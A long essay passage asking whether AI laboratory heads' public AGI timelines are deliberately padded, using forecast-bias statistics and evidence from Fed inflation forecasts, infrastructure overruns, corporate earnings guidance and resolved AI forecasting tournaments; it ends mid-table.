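Public dates can also lean early even if the people who give them don't distort them. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons why short predictions are published more often. People who think AI is close worry about it more, and so talk about it more. Publishers like alarming books. People who are optimistic about AI are more likely to become AI experts. Writers also prefer to say something surprising, although this favours extremely late dates as well as early ones. The essay *Thoughts on short timelines* describes a similar bias in the effective altruism community, where people who expect AGI soon are more likely to spend years discussing it.

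The remaining reason is that records of predictions can leave out people who expect AI later. The inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. A collection of AI predictions included Kurzweil's side but left out Kapor's, because "not by 2029" gives no date for a computer passing. Other late views may never be stated at all. If ten people write books about life in 2050, those who expect human-level AI before then will mention it, and those who expect it later will have no reason to.

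Most of these effects should be weaker in surveys, where people answer because they were asked, usually anonymously. AI Impacts therefore compared surveys with public statements and found that the statements had earlier median dates, by less than a decade "at a very rough estimate". Treating that gap as the size of the bias assumes that the two don't differ for some other reason, and AI Impacts says only that it knows of none. A bias of several years was also easier to ignore when typical predictions were decades away.

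### Hassabis's provocative words

In May 2026 Hassabis told Google's developer conference that humanity was standing in the "foothills of the singularity", meaning that it was approaching a point where AI transforms life beyond recognition. He discussed the phrase with Axios the following week, and Axios reported that he had chosen it to create more urgency among governments, economists and the public.

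Hassabis said the desire for urgency was "partly why I use some of the terms I used", and he called those terms "a little bit provocative", which is much milder than admitting that he exaggerates. The list of audiences is Axios's paraphrase, though he complained in the same interview that his economist friends were still not taking AGI seriously enough.

Hassabis admitted that he chose some of his language for a purpose. The phrase "foothills of the singularity" contains no date or probability. A doctor who tells a patient that he is "playing with fire", instead of quoting his risk of a heart attack, chooses her words to make him act without changing the risk. Similarly, Hassabis could sincerely expect AGI around 2030 and describe that belief in dull or vivid language. To show that the purpose also affected his date, someone would need evidence about the date itself, for example that he gave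 economists an earlier one than he gave his own staff.

If Hassabis's wish for urgency did affect his date, it would have made it earlier, because a late date gives governments less reason to hurry. Brin accused him of the opposite. The interview doesn't fit the regulation motive either, because Hassabis said that work on safety "needs to be accelerated" and spoke favourably of the US government's tentative moves towards testing new models before release. It does show that he thinks about how his words affect policymakers, so he is not the indifferent forecaster of the economists' model.

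### How far motive can go

Hassabis has reasons to give a late date and reasons to give an early one. He might favor a late date because he wants to beat it and avoid the embarrassment of missing it, and an early one because he wants to attract researchers and get economists' attention. Nobody has measured how strong these motives are, so nobody can say which way they should push his date, or by how much. An honest person in his job would have the same incentives, so listing them can't show that they influenced his date.

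Motive is still useful for deciding what to test. Given academics' incentives, one test is to compare what researchers say under their own names with what they say anonymously. For a laboratory head, another is to check whether he gives investors a different date than he gives regulators. One of Taylor's critics proposed asking AI researchers which opinions about timelines they would feel uncomfortable stating in public. Such a survey could show whether people are hiding short or long timelines, but not that any particular person had misstated his own.

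## Why a record of late forecasts does not prove intent

A record of late forecasts does not prove intent, because a stated date depends on what the speaker believes, how much more he fears being wrong in one direction than the other, and how candid he is. Suppose a laboratory head had given dates for twenty AI milestones and eighteen had arrived early. That record would look like better evidence of deliberate padding than a motive would, but it would show outsiders only how far off his dates were, not how much each of the three factors contributed.

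Economists call this an identification problem. Several explanations predict the same data, so more data of the same kind can't decide between them. Take three invented laboratory heads who all announce AGI in 8.3 years. (Nobody talks like that, but it keeps the arithmetic straight.)

| | His even-odds date in private | What he adds | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 8.3 years | nothing | |
| Bruno | 5 years | 3.3 years | a missed date would hurt him more than an early arrival |
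| Carl | 5 years | 3.3 years | he wants to be seen to beat the date |

If AGI arrives in year five, each man's date is 3.3 years too late. Adam was wrong, Bruno was cautious and Carl may well have been sandbagging. If they forecast the arrival of twenty more technologies in the same way, and each technology arrives when Bruno and Carl privately expected, the three records will still be identical.

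### The cheapest date to name

Bruno gets 3.3 years by choosing the stated date d, in years from now, that minimizes his expected penalty. If AGI actually takes T years, his penalty is a for each year it arrives after d and b for each year it arrives before d.

Suppose he moves the date one day later. If AGI arrives after d, he saves a day's worth of a. If it arrives before d, he pays a day's worth of b. Moving the date is worthwhile as long as the expected saving exceeds the expected cost, so he should stop where the two are equal:

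a × P(T > d) = b × P(T < d), which gives P(T < d) = a / (a + b)

The date that minimizes his expected loss is therefore the percentile a/(a + b) of his private belief, which is his median if both errors are equally bad. Bruno has the same timeline as the earlier forecaster, with a median of 5 years and a spread of 0.6. If a missed date is four times as bad for him as an early arrival (a = 4, b = 1), he should state his 80th percentile, which is 5 × e^(0.6 × 0.84), or about 8.3 years. At that point, moving the date one day later has a 20% chance of reducing his loss by four units and an 80% chance of increasing it by one, so on average he gains nothing by moving it.

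Whether Bruno has misled anyone depends on what he was asked, as it did for the executive who gave his 80th percentile. If a journalist asked for the date by which he thought AGI had an even chance of arriving, he knowingly gave one more than three years too late, though he did so as insurance and not so that he could beat the date.

Even professional surveys can be unclear about which number they want. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005) point out in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* that the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running quarterly survey of people who forecast the American economy, doesn't specify whether they should give the mean, the median or the most likely value.

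Now suppose Bruno also starts to enjoy praise, and each year that AGI arrives before his date brings him praise worth half a unit. This reduces his net loss per year of early arrival from 1 to 0.5. His best date becomes the percentile 4/4.5, or about the 89th, which is 10.4 years away. He has added two years purely in the hope that AGI will arrive before the date he gives. If the journalist asked for his even-odds date, he is now sandbagging.

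But a forecaster with the same beliefs and no interest in praise would also choose the percentile 8/9, and so state the same date, if they minded a missed date eight times as much as an early arrival. However many of their forecasts resolve, the outcomes cannot show which of the two wanted praise.

### Tests for bias

Statistical tests can still show whether a forecaster's errors lean one way, which someone would have to establish before asking why.

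The simplest test is whether the average forecast error is further from zero than chance would explain. Each error is the date the event happened minus the stated date, so a negative average means the forecasts tended to be too late.

The Mincer–Zarnowitz regression, named after the two economists who proposed it in 1969, fits a straight line to the outcomes and the forecasts:

outcome = α + β × forecast + error

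If the forecasts are unbiased, α should be 0 and β should be 1. When applied to waiting times, the regression can show how a forecaster pads his dates. Adding three years to every date gives α = −3 and β = 1, while doubling every waiting time gives α = 0 and β = 0.5. The regression can't show whether the padding is deliberate, because a forecaster who sincerely thinks everything takes twice as long as it does would produce the same line as one who doubles his estimates on purpose.

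Both tests treat any lean as a failure, but Bruno's dates lean late because he calculates correctly. In *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*, Elliott, Timmermann and Komunjer (2005) instead assumed that the forecaster was rational and asked how much worse one direction of error would have to be for him than the other to justify his record.

In the simplest version, the answer comes from counting. If events overtook 16 of a forecaster's 20 dates, he was in effect stating his 80th percentile, so a missed date must cost him four times as much as an early arrival. (If the penalties grow with the square of the error, as economists often assume, the best date is a related quantity called an expectile instead of a percentile. For Bruno it happens to be about 8.3 years as well.)

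This explanation could excuse almost any one-sided record, so the method includes a check. A rationally cautious forecaster's dates should be too late about 80% of the time, regardless of what he knew when he made the forecast. Suppose instead that they are too late 95% of the time when his previous forecast was also too late, and 60% of the time otherwise. No single weighting of late against early errors fits both figures, so he has not learned from his own mistakes.

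The check can detect a forecaster who fails to use available information, but Carl, who pads his dates consistently, would pass it as easily as Bruno.

In *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Elliott and colleagues applied the method to 108 participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, each with at least 20 quarters of forecasts. Ninety had underestimated the growth of American output (in current prices) on average. When the test assumed that overestimating growth was as bad for a forecaster as underestimating it, close to 30% failed, although only 5% should have failed by chance. When the test allowed one to be worse than the other, about 5% failed. The difference didn't have to be large, since for a typical forecaster it was enough that overestimating growth was perhaps one and a half times as bad as underestimating it.

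So most of these forecasters may have been cautious rather than irrational. The result doesn't establish this, because with so few forecasts per person the test would often miss real inefficiency, as Elliott and colleagues say. They also looked at a survey that gives forecasters' employers. Academics seemed to weigh errors in the two directions more equally than forecasters in banking and industry did, as one would expect if employers' interests matter, but there were only six academics.

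### Irrational or cautious?

*Bias in Federal Reserve inflation forecasts* (Capistrán, 2008) found that the Federal Reserve's staff systematically predicted too little inflation from the end of 1968 until Paul Volcker became chairman in August 1979, and too much from then until the middle of 1998. An earlier study that pooled the years up to 1991 had found no bias, because the errors from the two periods roughly cancelled out.

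The working-paper version, Capistrán Carmona's *Bias in Federal Reserve Inflation Forecasts* (2005), reports a later bias of about half a percentage point, so when the staff forecast 3%, inflation typically came in at 2.5%. For these errors to be rational, predicting too little inflation must have been about four times as bad for the Fed as predicting too much. For the period before Volcker, it must have been about one third as bad. Once he allowed for this asymmetry, Capistrán could no longer show that the Fed had failed to use the information in its own past errors or in commercial forecasts.

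His explanation is that the Fed under Volcker and his successor, Alan Greenspan, dreaded high inflation. A central bank with that fear will set interest rates a little higher than it otherwise would and leave a safety margin in its forecasts. The margin should be larger when the future is less certain, and Capistrán Carmona found that the spread among commercial forecasters helped predict the Fed's errors. Bruno's padding also grows with uncertainty. If his spread halved from 0.6 to 0.3, his 80th percentile would fall from 8.3 years to 6.4. But Carl would also shorten his padding if he wanted to keep the same 80% chance of beating his date, so this pattern fits both men.

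The main rival explanation is that the Fed made honest mistakes while learning how the economy had changed. In the 1990s, for example, productivity grew faster than early data showed, and officials kept expecting low unemployment to push up inflation. Capistrán replies that errors from learning should fade, whereas this bias lasted nearly twenty years. He also argues that learning can't explain why the bias changed direction so suddenly in 1979.

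His reply is strong if forecasters had only one thing to learn. But if the economy kept producing new surprises in the same direction, honest forecasters could have lagged behind for a long time. His estimate for the years before Volcker is also fragile because it rests on 41 observations, which he considers few enough to bias the result severely.

Caution is a believable explanation here mostly because of evidence from outside the forecasts. The errors changed direction when the chairman changed, and historians of the Fed describe Volcker and Greenspan as much more hostile to inflation than the chairmen before them. The Fed also kept these forecasts from the public for five years, so a wish for public approval is an unlikely motive, though it is harder to rule out for an AGI date given on stage.

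### How little a short record proves

Capistrán had 76 quarters of forecasts for the later period. Nobody has a comparable record for the head of an AI laboratory, so the practical question is what ten or twenty forecasts could show.

If a forecaster always states his median and his beliefs are sound, each event is equally likely to come before or after his date. The chance that nine or more of ten independent events arrive early is 11/1,024, or about 1.1%. A record like that would be fairly good evidence of bias if someone had picked the forecaster in advance. But if a journalist searched the records of a hundred such forecasters for the most suspicious one, she would have about a 66% chance of finding at least one that bad.

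That record would also be ordinary for Bruno. If he states his 80th percentile every time, nine or more of his ten dates will be too late about 38% of the time. A forecaster with a real but milder bias, whose dates are too late 70% of the time, would reach nine out of ten only 15% of the time, so a test that requires nine late dates would usually miss that bias.

Those figures assume that the events are independent, but AI milestones are not. Programming, mathematics and translation can all improve sooner than expected when laboratories find that larger models trained on more computing power do better at nearly everything. A forecaster who underestimated the effect of scale will predict dates that are too late for all three, so his errors are closer to one mistake than to three independent ones.

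Statisticians have a standard correction for this. If n forecast errors all have the same variance and each pair has a correlation of ρ, their average is only as informative as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent errors. With twenty forecasts and a correlation of 0.3, that is 20/6.7, or about three. If an unbiased forecaster makes three independent forecasts, all three will be too late one time in eight, which is hardly suspicious.

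Asking more questions of the same kind barely helps. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.3 even a thousand forecasts carry the information of fewer than three and a half independent ones. It helps more to add questions that don't share the cause, such as forecasts from different decades or about different technologies. AGI is the extreme case. If fifty people give dates for it under one definition, a single event will settle all fifty, and if it comes early, most of them may look like sandbaggers at once.

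### Delusion or deception

Some records are long and varied enough to make bias almost certain, and people still argue about its cause.

For years the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, published outlooks that showed solar power growing much more slowly than it did. A sandbagged AGI date would also turn out to be too late. Some critics suspected the agency of favouring fossil fuels, while others thought its models were slow to reflect falling costs. The agency replied that its main scenarios described what would happen if governments followed existing or announced policies, and were not forecasts. Governments then adopted new policies.

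The reply has some merit, because a conditional projection isn't wrong merely because its condition fails. But it doesn't explain every miss, since solar panels also became cheaper faster than the scenarios assumed. Readers who took the scenarios for forecasts were misled either way. Still, the agency would not have won any credit for solar power beating its numbers, and nobody has suggested another motive for sandbagging.

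Forecasts for large construction projects err in the opposite direction, towards optimism. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, found that nine out of ten transport projects had cost more than forecast, with rail projects going over by 45% on average. The underestimates had not shrunk in seventy years, and the researchers concluded that error couldn't explain them and that lying seemed to be the best explanation.

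Capistrán took a lasting bias as a sign of rational caution, while Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl took one that lasted seventy years as a sign of deceit. Persistence alone establishes neither, because people can also keep making the same honest mistake. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) describes an experiment in which psychology students gave what they considered realistic predictions of when they would finish their theses. The average student took 55 days, 22 more than predicted, though no one was paid to be optimistic.

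By 2009 Flyvbjerg had a less accusatory account. He and his co-authors attributed forecasting errors to delusion (honest mistakes), deception or bad luck. They considered delusion and deception complementary, and admitted that the two are often hard to tell apart in practice. They suggested looking at the forecaster's situation, because delusion is more likely when forecasters get little feedback and deception is more likely when they gain from a wrong forecast. Weather forecasters get quick feedback and have no reason to lie, so they do well. Video-game companies release titles often enough to learn from past delays, yet they keep announcing release dates they don't meet, which points to deception. Someone building a one-off concert hall gets little feedback and also gains from a wrong forecast, so both delusion and deception are more likely.

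The case of an AI laboratory's head would be similar to that of the concert hall. AGI arrives only once, so he gets almost no feedback on his forecasts of it. He also has plenty of incentives to shift the date he states, some toward earlier dates and others toward later ones.

Comparing rail with road projects gives much better evidence of intent than a list of overruns, because the forecasters had different incentives. Promoters of rail projects usually compete for grants, so a low cost estimate can win them money, whereas road builders tend to share a fixed budget. Rail costs overran by about twice as much on average. A study of inaccurate traffic forecasts also recorded "deliberately slanted forecasts" as a main cause for 25% of rail projects and no road projects. But incentives may not explain the whole difference. As Flyvbjerg and colleagues note, countries build roads more often than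 railways, so road forecasters also have more chances to learn.

Other researchers reject the whole framework. TransportXtra's *Academics clash over causes of transport project cost rises* reports that Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, two academics in Australia, called Flyvbjerg's conclusions "akin to being fake news" and said no evidence supported delusion and deception as the main explanations for overruns. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) replied with a paper on good and bad practice in studying overruns, which begins with the need to define and measure them consistently. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, then argued that even the evidence for honest over-optimism came from flawed methods. If the size of an overrun depends on which budget a researcher starts from, the two sides may not be explaining the same errors.

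The strongest evidence of deception came from people who knew the private numbers. One British planner told Flyvbjerg's researchers that planners often know the real costs and that the budget is too low, but find it hard to tell the politicians. In an extreme example, the government of New South Wales announced a budget of 7 million Australian dollars for the Sydney Opera House, which ended up costing 102 million. The architect's son later said that the published budget was an eighth of the real one, which would make the real one about 56 million. On his figures, roughly half of the overrun was known from the start, and the rest was error, bad luck or changes to the plan. He had a reason to say so, since his father had taken the blame, but nobody could have estimated the split without a figure for the private budget.

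## How deliberately low forecasts were detected in business

Accounting researchers have far better data on understated forecasts than exist for opera houses or AGI. Companies on American stock exchanges report their profits every quarter, and many publish a forecast beforehand, called guidance. Analysts at banks and brokerages also publish forecasts, and the average or median of these is called the analyst consensus. If the consensus is 50 cents of profit per share and the company reports 52, the earnings surprise is two cents. A low profit forecast is like a late AGI date because both are easier to beat.

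Managers have good reason to want earnings slightly above analysts' forecasts. *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* (Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki, 2004) describes earlier findings that a share price falls further after a company misses a forecast than it rises after the company beats one by the same amount. Earlier research also found that investors paid a premium for companies that beat a forecast they had talked down, even though talking analysts down should lower the share price straight away and the later beat might only recover that loss.

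### Forecasts that drift down

A manager who is about to sell shares gains the most from results that beat forecasts. Many companies let their executives trade only in the weeks after an announcement, so these sales usually come soon after the results. Richardson and colleagues therefore compared 53,653 company-quarters from 1984 to 2001 by whether directors and officers sold more shares than they bought in the 20 trading days after the results. Companies had met or beaten the analysts' final forecast in 66% of the quarters followed by net selling, compared with 54% of the others.

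The researchers tested whether insiders were simply selling after good news by looking at quarters in which the company earned less than analysts had first forecast. In 27% of those quarters that ended with insiders selling, analysts had cut their forecasts far enough for the company to meet or beat the last one, compared with 21% of those in which insiders didn't sell. Good news is a less likely explanation here, because profits had fallen short of the original forecast.

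The timing also fits. Analysts' forecasts of annual profits started too high throughout the period, and until 1991 the typical forecast was still too high when the results came out. From 1992 it fell below the eventual result two or three months before the announcement. By then managers had more to gain from low forecasts. The average value of chief executives' stock options grew by over 680% between 1980 and 1994, against 97% for salary and bonus, and a rule change in May 1991 let executives sell shares as soon as they exercised their options. But many other things changed in the 1990s, so the comparison between sellers and non-sellers is better evidence.

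Richardson and colleagues could not observe what managers intended or what they told analysts. Other researchers compared companies that just met analysts' consensus forecast with those that just missed it. They found signs that managers had talked forecasts down, but no signs that managers did so more when selling shares.

Even if share sales explain the whole gap between 66% and 54%, about 54 of every 66 sellers that met or beat the forecast would have done so anyway. The study can therefore show a tendency among thousands of companies, but anyone who used it to accuse a particular seller would usually be wrong.

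### Results just above the forecast

Companies beat the consensus forecast by a cent much more often than they miss it by a cent. If surprises were only noise, the two should happen about equally often. The usual explanation is that managers adjust the accounts, for example by booking a sale a few days early. Payne and Robb found in *Earnings Management* that managers seem to have more incentive to raise reported income when analysts' forecasts are close together.

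But close forecasts are also a sign that profits are easy to predict, which suggests another explanation. Lowering a forecast slightly raises the chance of meeting it more when profits are predictable. Suppose an analyst expects 20 cents a share but publishes 19 to please the managers, who are useful sources of information. If every result from 18 to 22 cents is equally likely, the company has a 75% chance of reaching 19. If every result from 0 to 40 cents is equally likely, the chance is only about 53%.

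American data from 1993 to 2013 fit this explanation. Analysts' forecasts were about 50% more spread out before companies missed the consensus by one or two cents than before they beat it by the same margin. Once researchers controlled for the spread, most of the apparent links between small beats and companies' freedom to adjust their accounts disappeared.

This explanation does not implicate the company's accountants, but it still involves someone shading a forecast on purpose. Results could also pile up just above the forecast without any shading if misses tend to be larger than beats, because beats would then cluster close to the forecast while misses were scattered.

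Analysts' reports contain some evidence of deliberately low forecasts. In a study published in *The Accounting Review*, researchers tested whether analysts convey news about earnings without changing their forecasts. The study covered 8,860 analysts and 7,933 companies, according to the American Accounting Association. Washington University in St. Louis reports that analysts put good news into the text and the share-price targets while keeping the profit forecast low enough for the company to beat. Clients who read the whole report get the analyst's real view, while everyone else sees the low forecast. The researchers could detect this because the analysts had expressed two different views in the same report.

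### What managers really expect

Most earnings guidance is now a range, such as 48 to 52 cents a share. Ciconte, Kirk and Tucker argue in *Does the midpoint of range earnings forecasts represent managers’ expectations?* (*Review of Accounting Studies*, 2013) that the midpoint is the wrong number to take from such a range, though a reader who wants a single number will probably use it. In quarterly guidance from 1996 to 2010, 41.4% of results were above the top of the range, 16.2% were exactly at the top and 42.4% were below it, so the top was roughly the median result.

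From 1996 to 2001 the typical result fell at the midpoint of the forecast range, and from 2002 to 2010 it fell at the top. Around the time of the change, a rule called Regulation Fair Disclosure stopped managers from privately guiding analysts, and accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom made investors suspicious of adjusted profits. Ciconte and colleagues think managers responded by setting their public ranges low instead.

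The researchers couldn't see what managers expected, so they assumed those expectations were right on average and used actual earnings in their place. That assumption fails for a manager who is honest but too pessimistic. If he sincerely expected 50 cents and his company kept earning 52, the method would treat him as if he had expected 52.

However, there is some evidence against honest pessimism as the explanation. Among companies that gave guidance at least twice for the same quarter, results in the later period tended to come in above the midpoint of the first range, and this tendency was much stronger for the last range. Honest errors should shrink as managers learn more about the quarter, whereas the pressure to set a beatable number grows as the announcement approaches.

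A more direct approach is to ask the managers. Call, Hribar and colleagues (2023), in *Corporate Managers’ Perspectives on Forward-Looking Guidance*, surveyed 357 managers at listed American companies in June 2021. About 120 of them answered a question about where their company's internal profit forecast was likely to be, compared with the range it published:

| Internal forecast | Managers who called this very likely |
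|---|---|
| above the top of the range | 24% |
| in the upper half | 36% |
| at the midpoint | 29% |
| in the lower half | 3% |
| below the bottom of the range | 3% |

Call and colleagues add the first two figures and report that 60% of managers privately expect more than the midpoint. Managers rated each position separately, so the sum may count some of them twice, but the tendency to set the range low is clear. Yet 95% of all managers whose companies gave any kind of guidance said that it conveyed their expectation and not an aspiration. Many of them apparently think a range can convey their expectation even when its midpoint is below what they expect.

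The surveyed managers also rated reasons why a company might forecast conservatively. About 46% said that wanting leeway in case of an unexpected downturn completely explained it, and 25% said the same of wanting analysts to issue forecasts the company could beat. Bruno, the cautious laboratory head, had the first reason for his late date. Carl's reason was closer to the second, although a beatable forecast also protects against a miss. If managers are embarrassed to admit that they want to look good, the survey probably understates that motive.

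One manager openly described setting guidance deliberately low. With an internal budget of about $3 a share, the manager would probably guide to $2.90, raise the figure a little each quarter until it reached $2.97, and then beat it by three cents. "That's how we play the game," the manager said. This account is much better evidence of sandbagging than a series of earnings above guidance, because it includes the private number, the public number and the reason for the difference.

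Managers also overestimate how accurate their forecasts are. On average they gave a 78% chance that profits would fall within the range they first published, but their companies' past results had done so only 31% of the time. Among managers who were at least 70% confident, results outside the range were more often above it than below. Deliberate caution explains part of this, but managers who misjudge their accuracy so badly may also misjudge their profits. The survey therefore supports the claim that managers publish forecasts lower than they expect, but casts doubt on the assumption that their private expectations are right on average.

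### Beating the forecast again and again

To show that a laboratory head was sandbagging, a critic would probably look for a long run of forecasts that the head had comfortably beaten. *Does Lowball Guidance Work?*, on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, summarizes a study by Jing Chen, Michael Jung and Michael Tang of companies with records like that. They found 329 companies among 2,953 between 2001 and 2017, or about 11%, that had beaten their own guidance by at least five cents a share in four or more consecutive quarters. They compared these with companies that had met their guidance or beaten it by one to four cents for four quarters in a row.

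They tested whether managers set guidance low to please analysts and investors, or had real trouble predicting their profits and erred on the side of caution. The evidence for the second explanation was stronger. Before their streaks, the lowballing companies had grown faster than the comparison group, and their profits had been more volatile. Companies trying to please short-term investors should also have had many more of them as shareholders, but the evidence that the lowballing companies did was only marginal. The streaks also tended to end as growth slowed.

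A company can repeatedly beat its own guidance without any deceit. Suppose its sales are growing by 40% a year, and its managers expect growth to fall to 25% because fast growth usually slows. If growth stays at 40% for six quarters, they will beat their guidance six times. When growth slows, the streak will end even though the managers are no more honest than before. All six beats may come from a single mistake, as with forecasts of related AI milestones. Repeated beats are therefore weaker evidence of manipulation, because the companies most likely to have long streaks are also the ones whose managers find forecasting hardest.

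But the study doesn't rule out deliberately low guidance, because growth alone can't be used to tell strategy from uncertainty. Ciconte and colleagues found more shading at fast-growing companies and took it as a sign of strategy, while Chen, Jung and Tang took fast growth as a sign of uncertainty. Fast-growing companies also suffer most when they miss a forecast, according to research that Richardson and colleagues cite, so their managers have more reason to set guidance low.

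Chen, Jung and Tang think some companies probably start a streak of low guidance by accident and keep it going on purpose. Companies had something to gain at first, since shares in those that lowballed did better than shares in the comparison group during the first year. A director of research quoted in the article that first described guidance as lowballing said that "for the first three or four quarters, you look like a hero." But analysts eventually raised their own forecasts to allow for the low guidance, and the shares did no better than the comparison group in the second year. The typical streak lasted six quarters.

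### What made detection possible

Researchers could detect low forecasts in business because they had four things:

- many outcomes to compare with forecasts
- a measure of the outcome that nearly everyone accepts
- a payoff that differs between forecasters and over time
- some access to what the forecaster privately expects

No study had all four in full, and each was weaker for what it lacked. For example, Richardson and colleagues had the first three but could not observe intentions, while the survey had the fourth but relied on what managers were willing to admit.

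An AGI date fails the first condition because detecting a small amount of padding takes many outcomes, and AGI arrives only once. The manager with a $3 budget first forecast $2.90, about 3% too low. If a laboratory head padded a five-year wait for AGI by the same proportion, his date would be two months late. Profits and waiting times aren't really comparable, but a single arrival couldn't reveal padding that small, and two months is well within the possible gap between Brin's date and Hassabis's.

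Repeated forecasts also let the audience learn to correct for bias. Analysts learned to discount lowball guidance after seeing it turn out too low several times, and in the later years Ciconte and colleagues studied, share prices moved as though investors were relying on the top of the guidance range. People who hear an AGI date can't learn how much to adjust it this way, because AGI has never arrived before.

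The second condition is an agreed measure. Companies report profits on a schedule and auditors check the annual accounts, so a manager who forecast 50 cents cannot easily claim that 45 was a success. Profits are still open to some dispute, since companies often forecast a profit figure that excludes certain costs. AGI has no auditor, no reporting date and, as the exchange between Brin and Hassabis showed, no common definition. The head of a laboratory may also be the one who announces that AGI has arrived, much as OpenAI measured its own progress towards an AI research intern.

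A manager can beat a forecast by lowering the forecast or by inflating the profit. Research that Ciconte and colleagues cite found that after the Enron scandal, managers relied less on adjusting profits and more on managing expectations. With AGI, the outcome is easier to adjust than the forecast, because a laboratory head can declare success under a lenient definition. He therefore has less need to give a late date. If he announces AGI before his forecast date, outsiders will have trouble telling whether his forecast was too late or his definition too generous.

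The third condition, a payoff that varies, lets researchers compare forecasters who have a reason to distort their forecasts with forecasters who don't. Richardson and colleagues could use share sales for this because insiders must report them to the regulator. Managers' incentives also change as results come in. In 29,559 annual profit forecasts that American companies issued alongside their current results between 2001 and 2019, companies whose results had missed expectations tended to forecast too high, and companies whose results had beaten them by more than two cents tended to forecast too low. Constant caution can't explain a bias that changes direction, although managers who sincerely treat every surprise as a fluke would produce the same pattern. The bias was stronger when managers had more reason to worry about their careers, which is some evidence of intent.

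A similar test for AGI might compare the dates that heads of AI labs give just before raising money with those they give at other times. But investors probably prefer early dates, and any credit for beating a late one would come years later. Earlier dates before each funding round would suggest hype, while unchanged dates wouldn't rule out sandbagging. Lab heads are also few and under broadly similar pressures, so researchers have no obvious comparison group.

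The fourth condition is access to private expectations. Call and colleagues could ask managers about theirs because conservative guidance is routine and one manager's answer is hard to pick out among a hundred others. The heads of the leading AI laboratories are too few to have that anonymity. If five of them were surveyed anonymously, each would know before answering that if he gave a date much earlier than his public one, journalists would soon be guessing who he was.

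Still, good evidence on the fourth condition could make up for much of the missing evidence on the others. The manager with the $3 budget needed no statistics to show that $2.90 was too low, and the manager's account also shows the motive, because it includes the plan to come in three cents ahead. If a laboratory head's private even-odds date was recorded on the day he publicly gave a later one as his best guess, that record would show that he had misstated his belief, whether or not AGI had arrived. It would not show that he did so in order to beat the public date.

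## What resolved AI forecasts show

Nobody has produced a record like that for a laboratory head, and nobody can score an AGI date yet because AGI has not arrived. But more than a hundred shorter-term questions about AI have resolved, such as whether it would win a mathematics medal by 2025 or how much AI companies would be earning at the end of that year.

Most of the people who answered these forecasting questions were not developing AI themselves, so they can't have been planning to beat their own forecasts. If their forecasts were still too late, something other than sandbagging made them late. If laboratory heads were sandbagging in addition to being affected by those other causes, their forecasts should be even later.

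### Size and direction of error

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Three years earlier, a group of superforecasters (people selected for excellent records on short-run, mostly geopolitical questions) had put the chance of this at 2.3%. The squared error of that forecast is (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95.

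An enthusiast who gave 97.7% to another milestone that failed to arrive would also score 0.95. Squaring removes the sign, so the Brier score measures how wrong a forecaster was but not whether he expected too little or too much. Because sandbagging makes forecasts late, the unsquared gap, p − o, is worth keeping as well. It is −0.977 for the first forecaster and +0.977 for the enthusiast.

Many AI forecasting questions ask for a number on a fixed day instead of a date. These forecasts can also be too late. If someone predicts that AI will score 60% on a test by December and it scores 80%, AI progressed faster than predicted, just as if it had reached a milestone before the predicted date.

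### Forecasters with nothing to deliver

The 2.3% comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts between June and October 2022. It rewarded them for accuracy and for arguments that persuaded others. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

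| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

An event with a 9% chance still happens about one time in eleven, so no single row proves much. All four forecasts missed in the same direction, but better language models contributed to all four results, so they are closer to one surprise than to four independent ones.

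The same people were far too optimistic about green technology, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the experts expected 0.60 million. The machines captured 0.01 million. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

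Results from an earlier tournament, which offered prize money, were more mixed. The grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned its questions about AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus in 2019. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reviews the 69 of 111 questions that had resolved and examines where each true value fell in the crowd's forecast distribution. If forecasts are unbiased, the true value should fall above the median half the time, in the top tenth of the distribution a tenth of the time, and so on.

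When all the questions were pooled, the crowd's forecasts leaned neither early nor late. AI scored higher on benchmarks (standard tests of what models can do) than the crowd expected, but computing power and the number of new research papers grew more slowly than expected. Economic measures also came in slightly below the forecasts, though chance could explain the difference. A tournament with only benchmark questions would have shown that forecasters expected progress too late, while one without them would have shown that they expected it too early.

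Prieto doubts that some of the other measures are informative about AI. One ranked supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and counts of new papers may rise and fall with conference deadlines. Most of the questions also resolved before ChatGPT's release or soon after it, so they cover a period of slower progress than the one in which laboratory heads have been giving AGI dates.

### A survey of enthusiasts

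Around the beginning of 2025 AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its readers to forecast the year. 421 people answered. Half of them expected machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they were about as far from sceptics as a survey could find. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, compared their median forecasts with the outcomes:

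| | When the survey opened | Median forecast | End of 2025 | Error |
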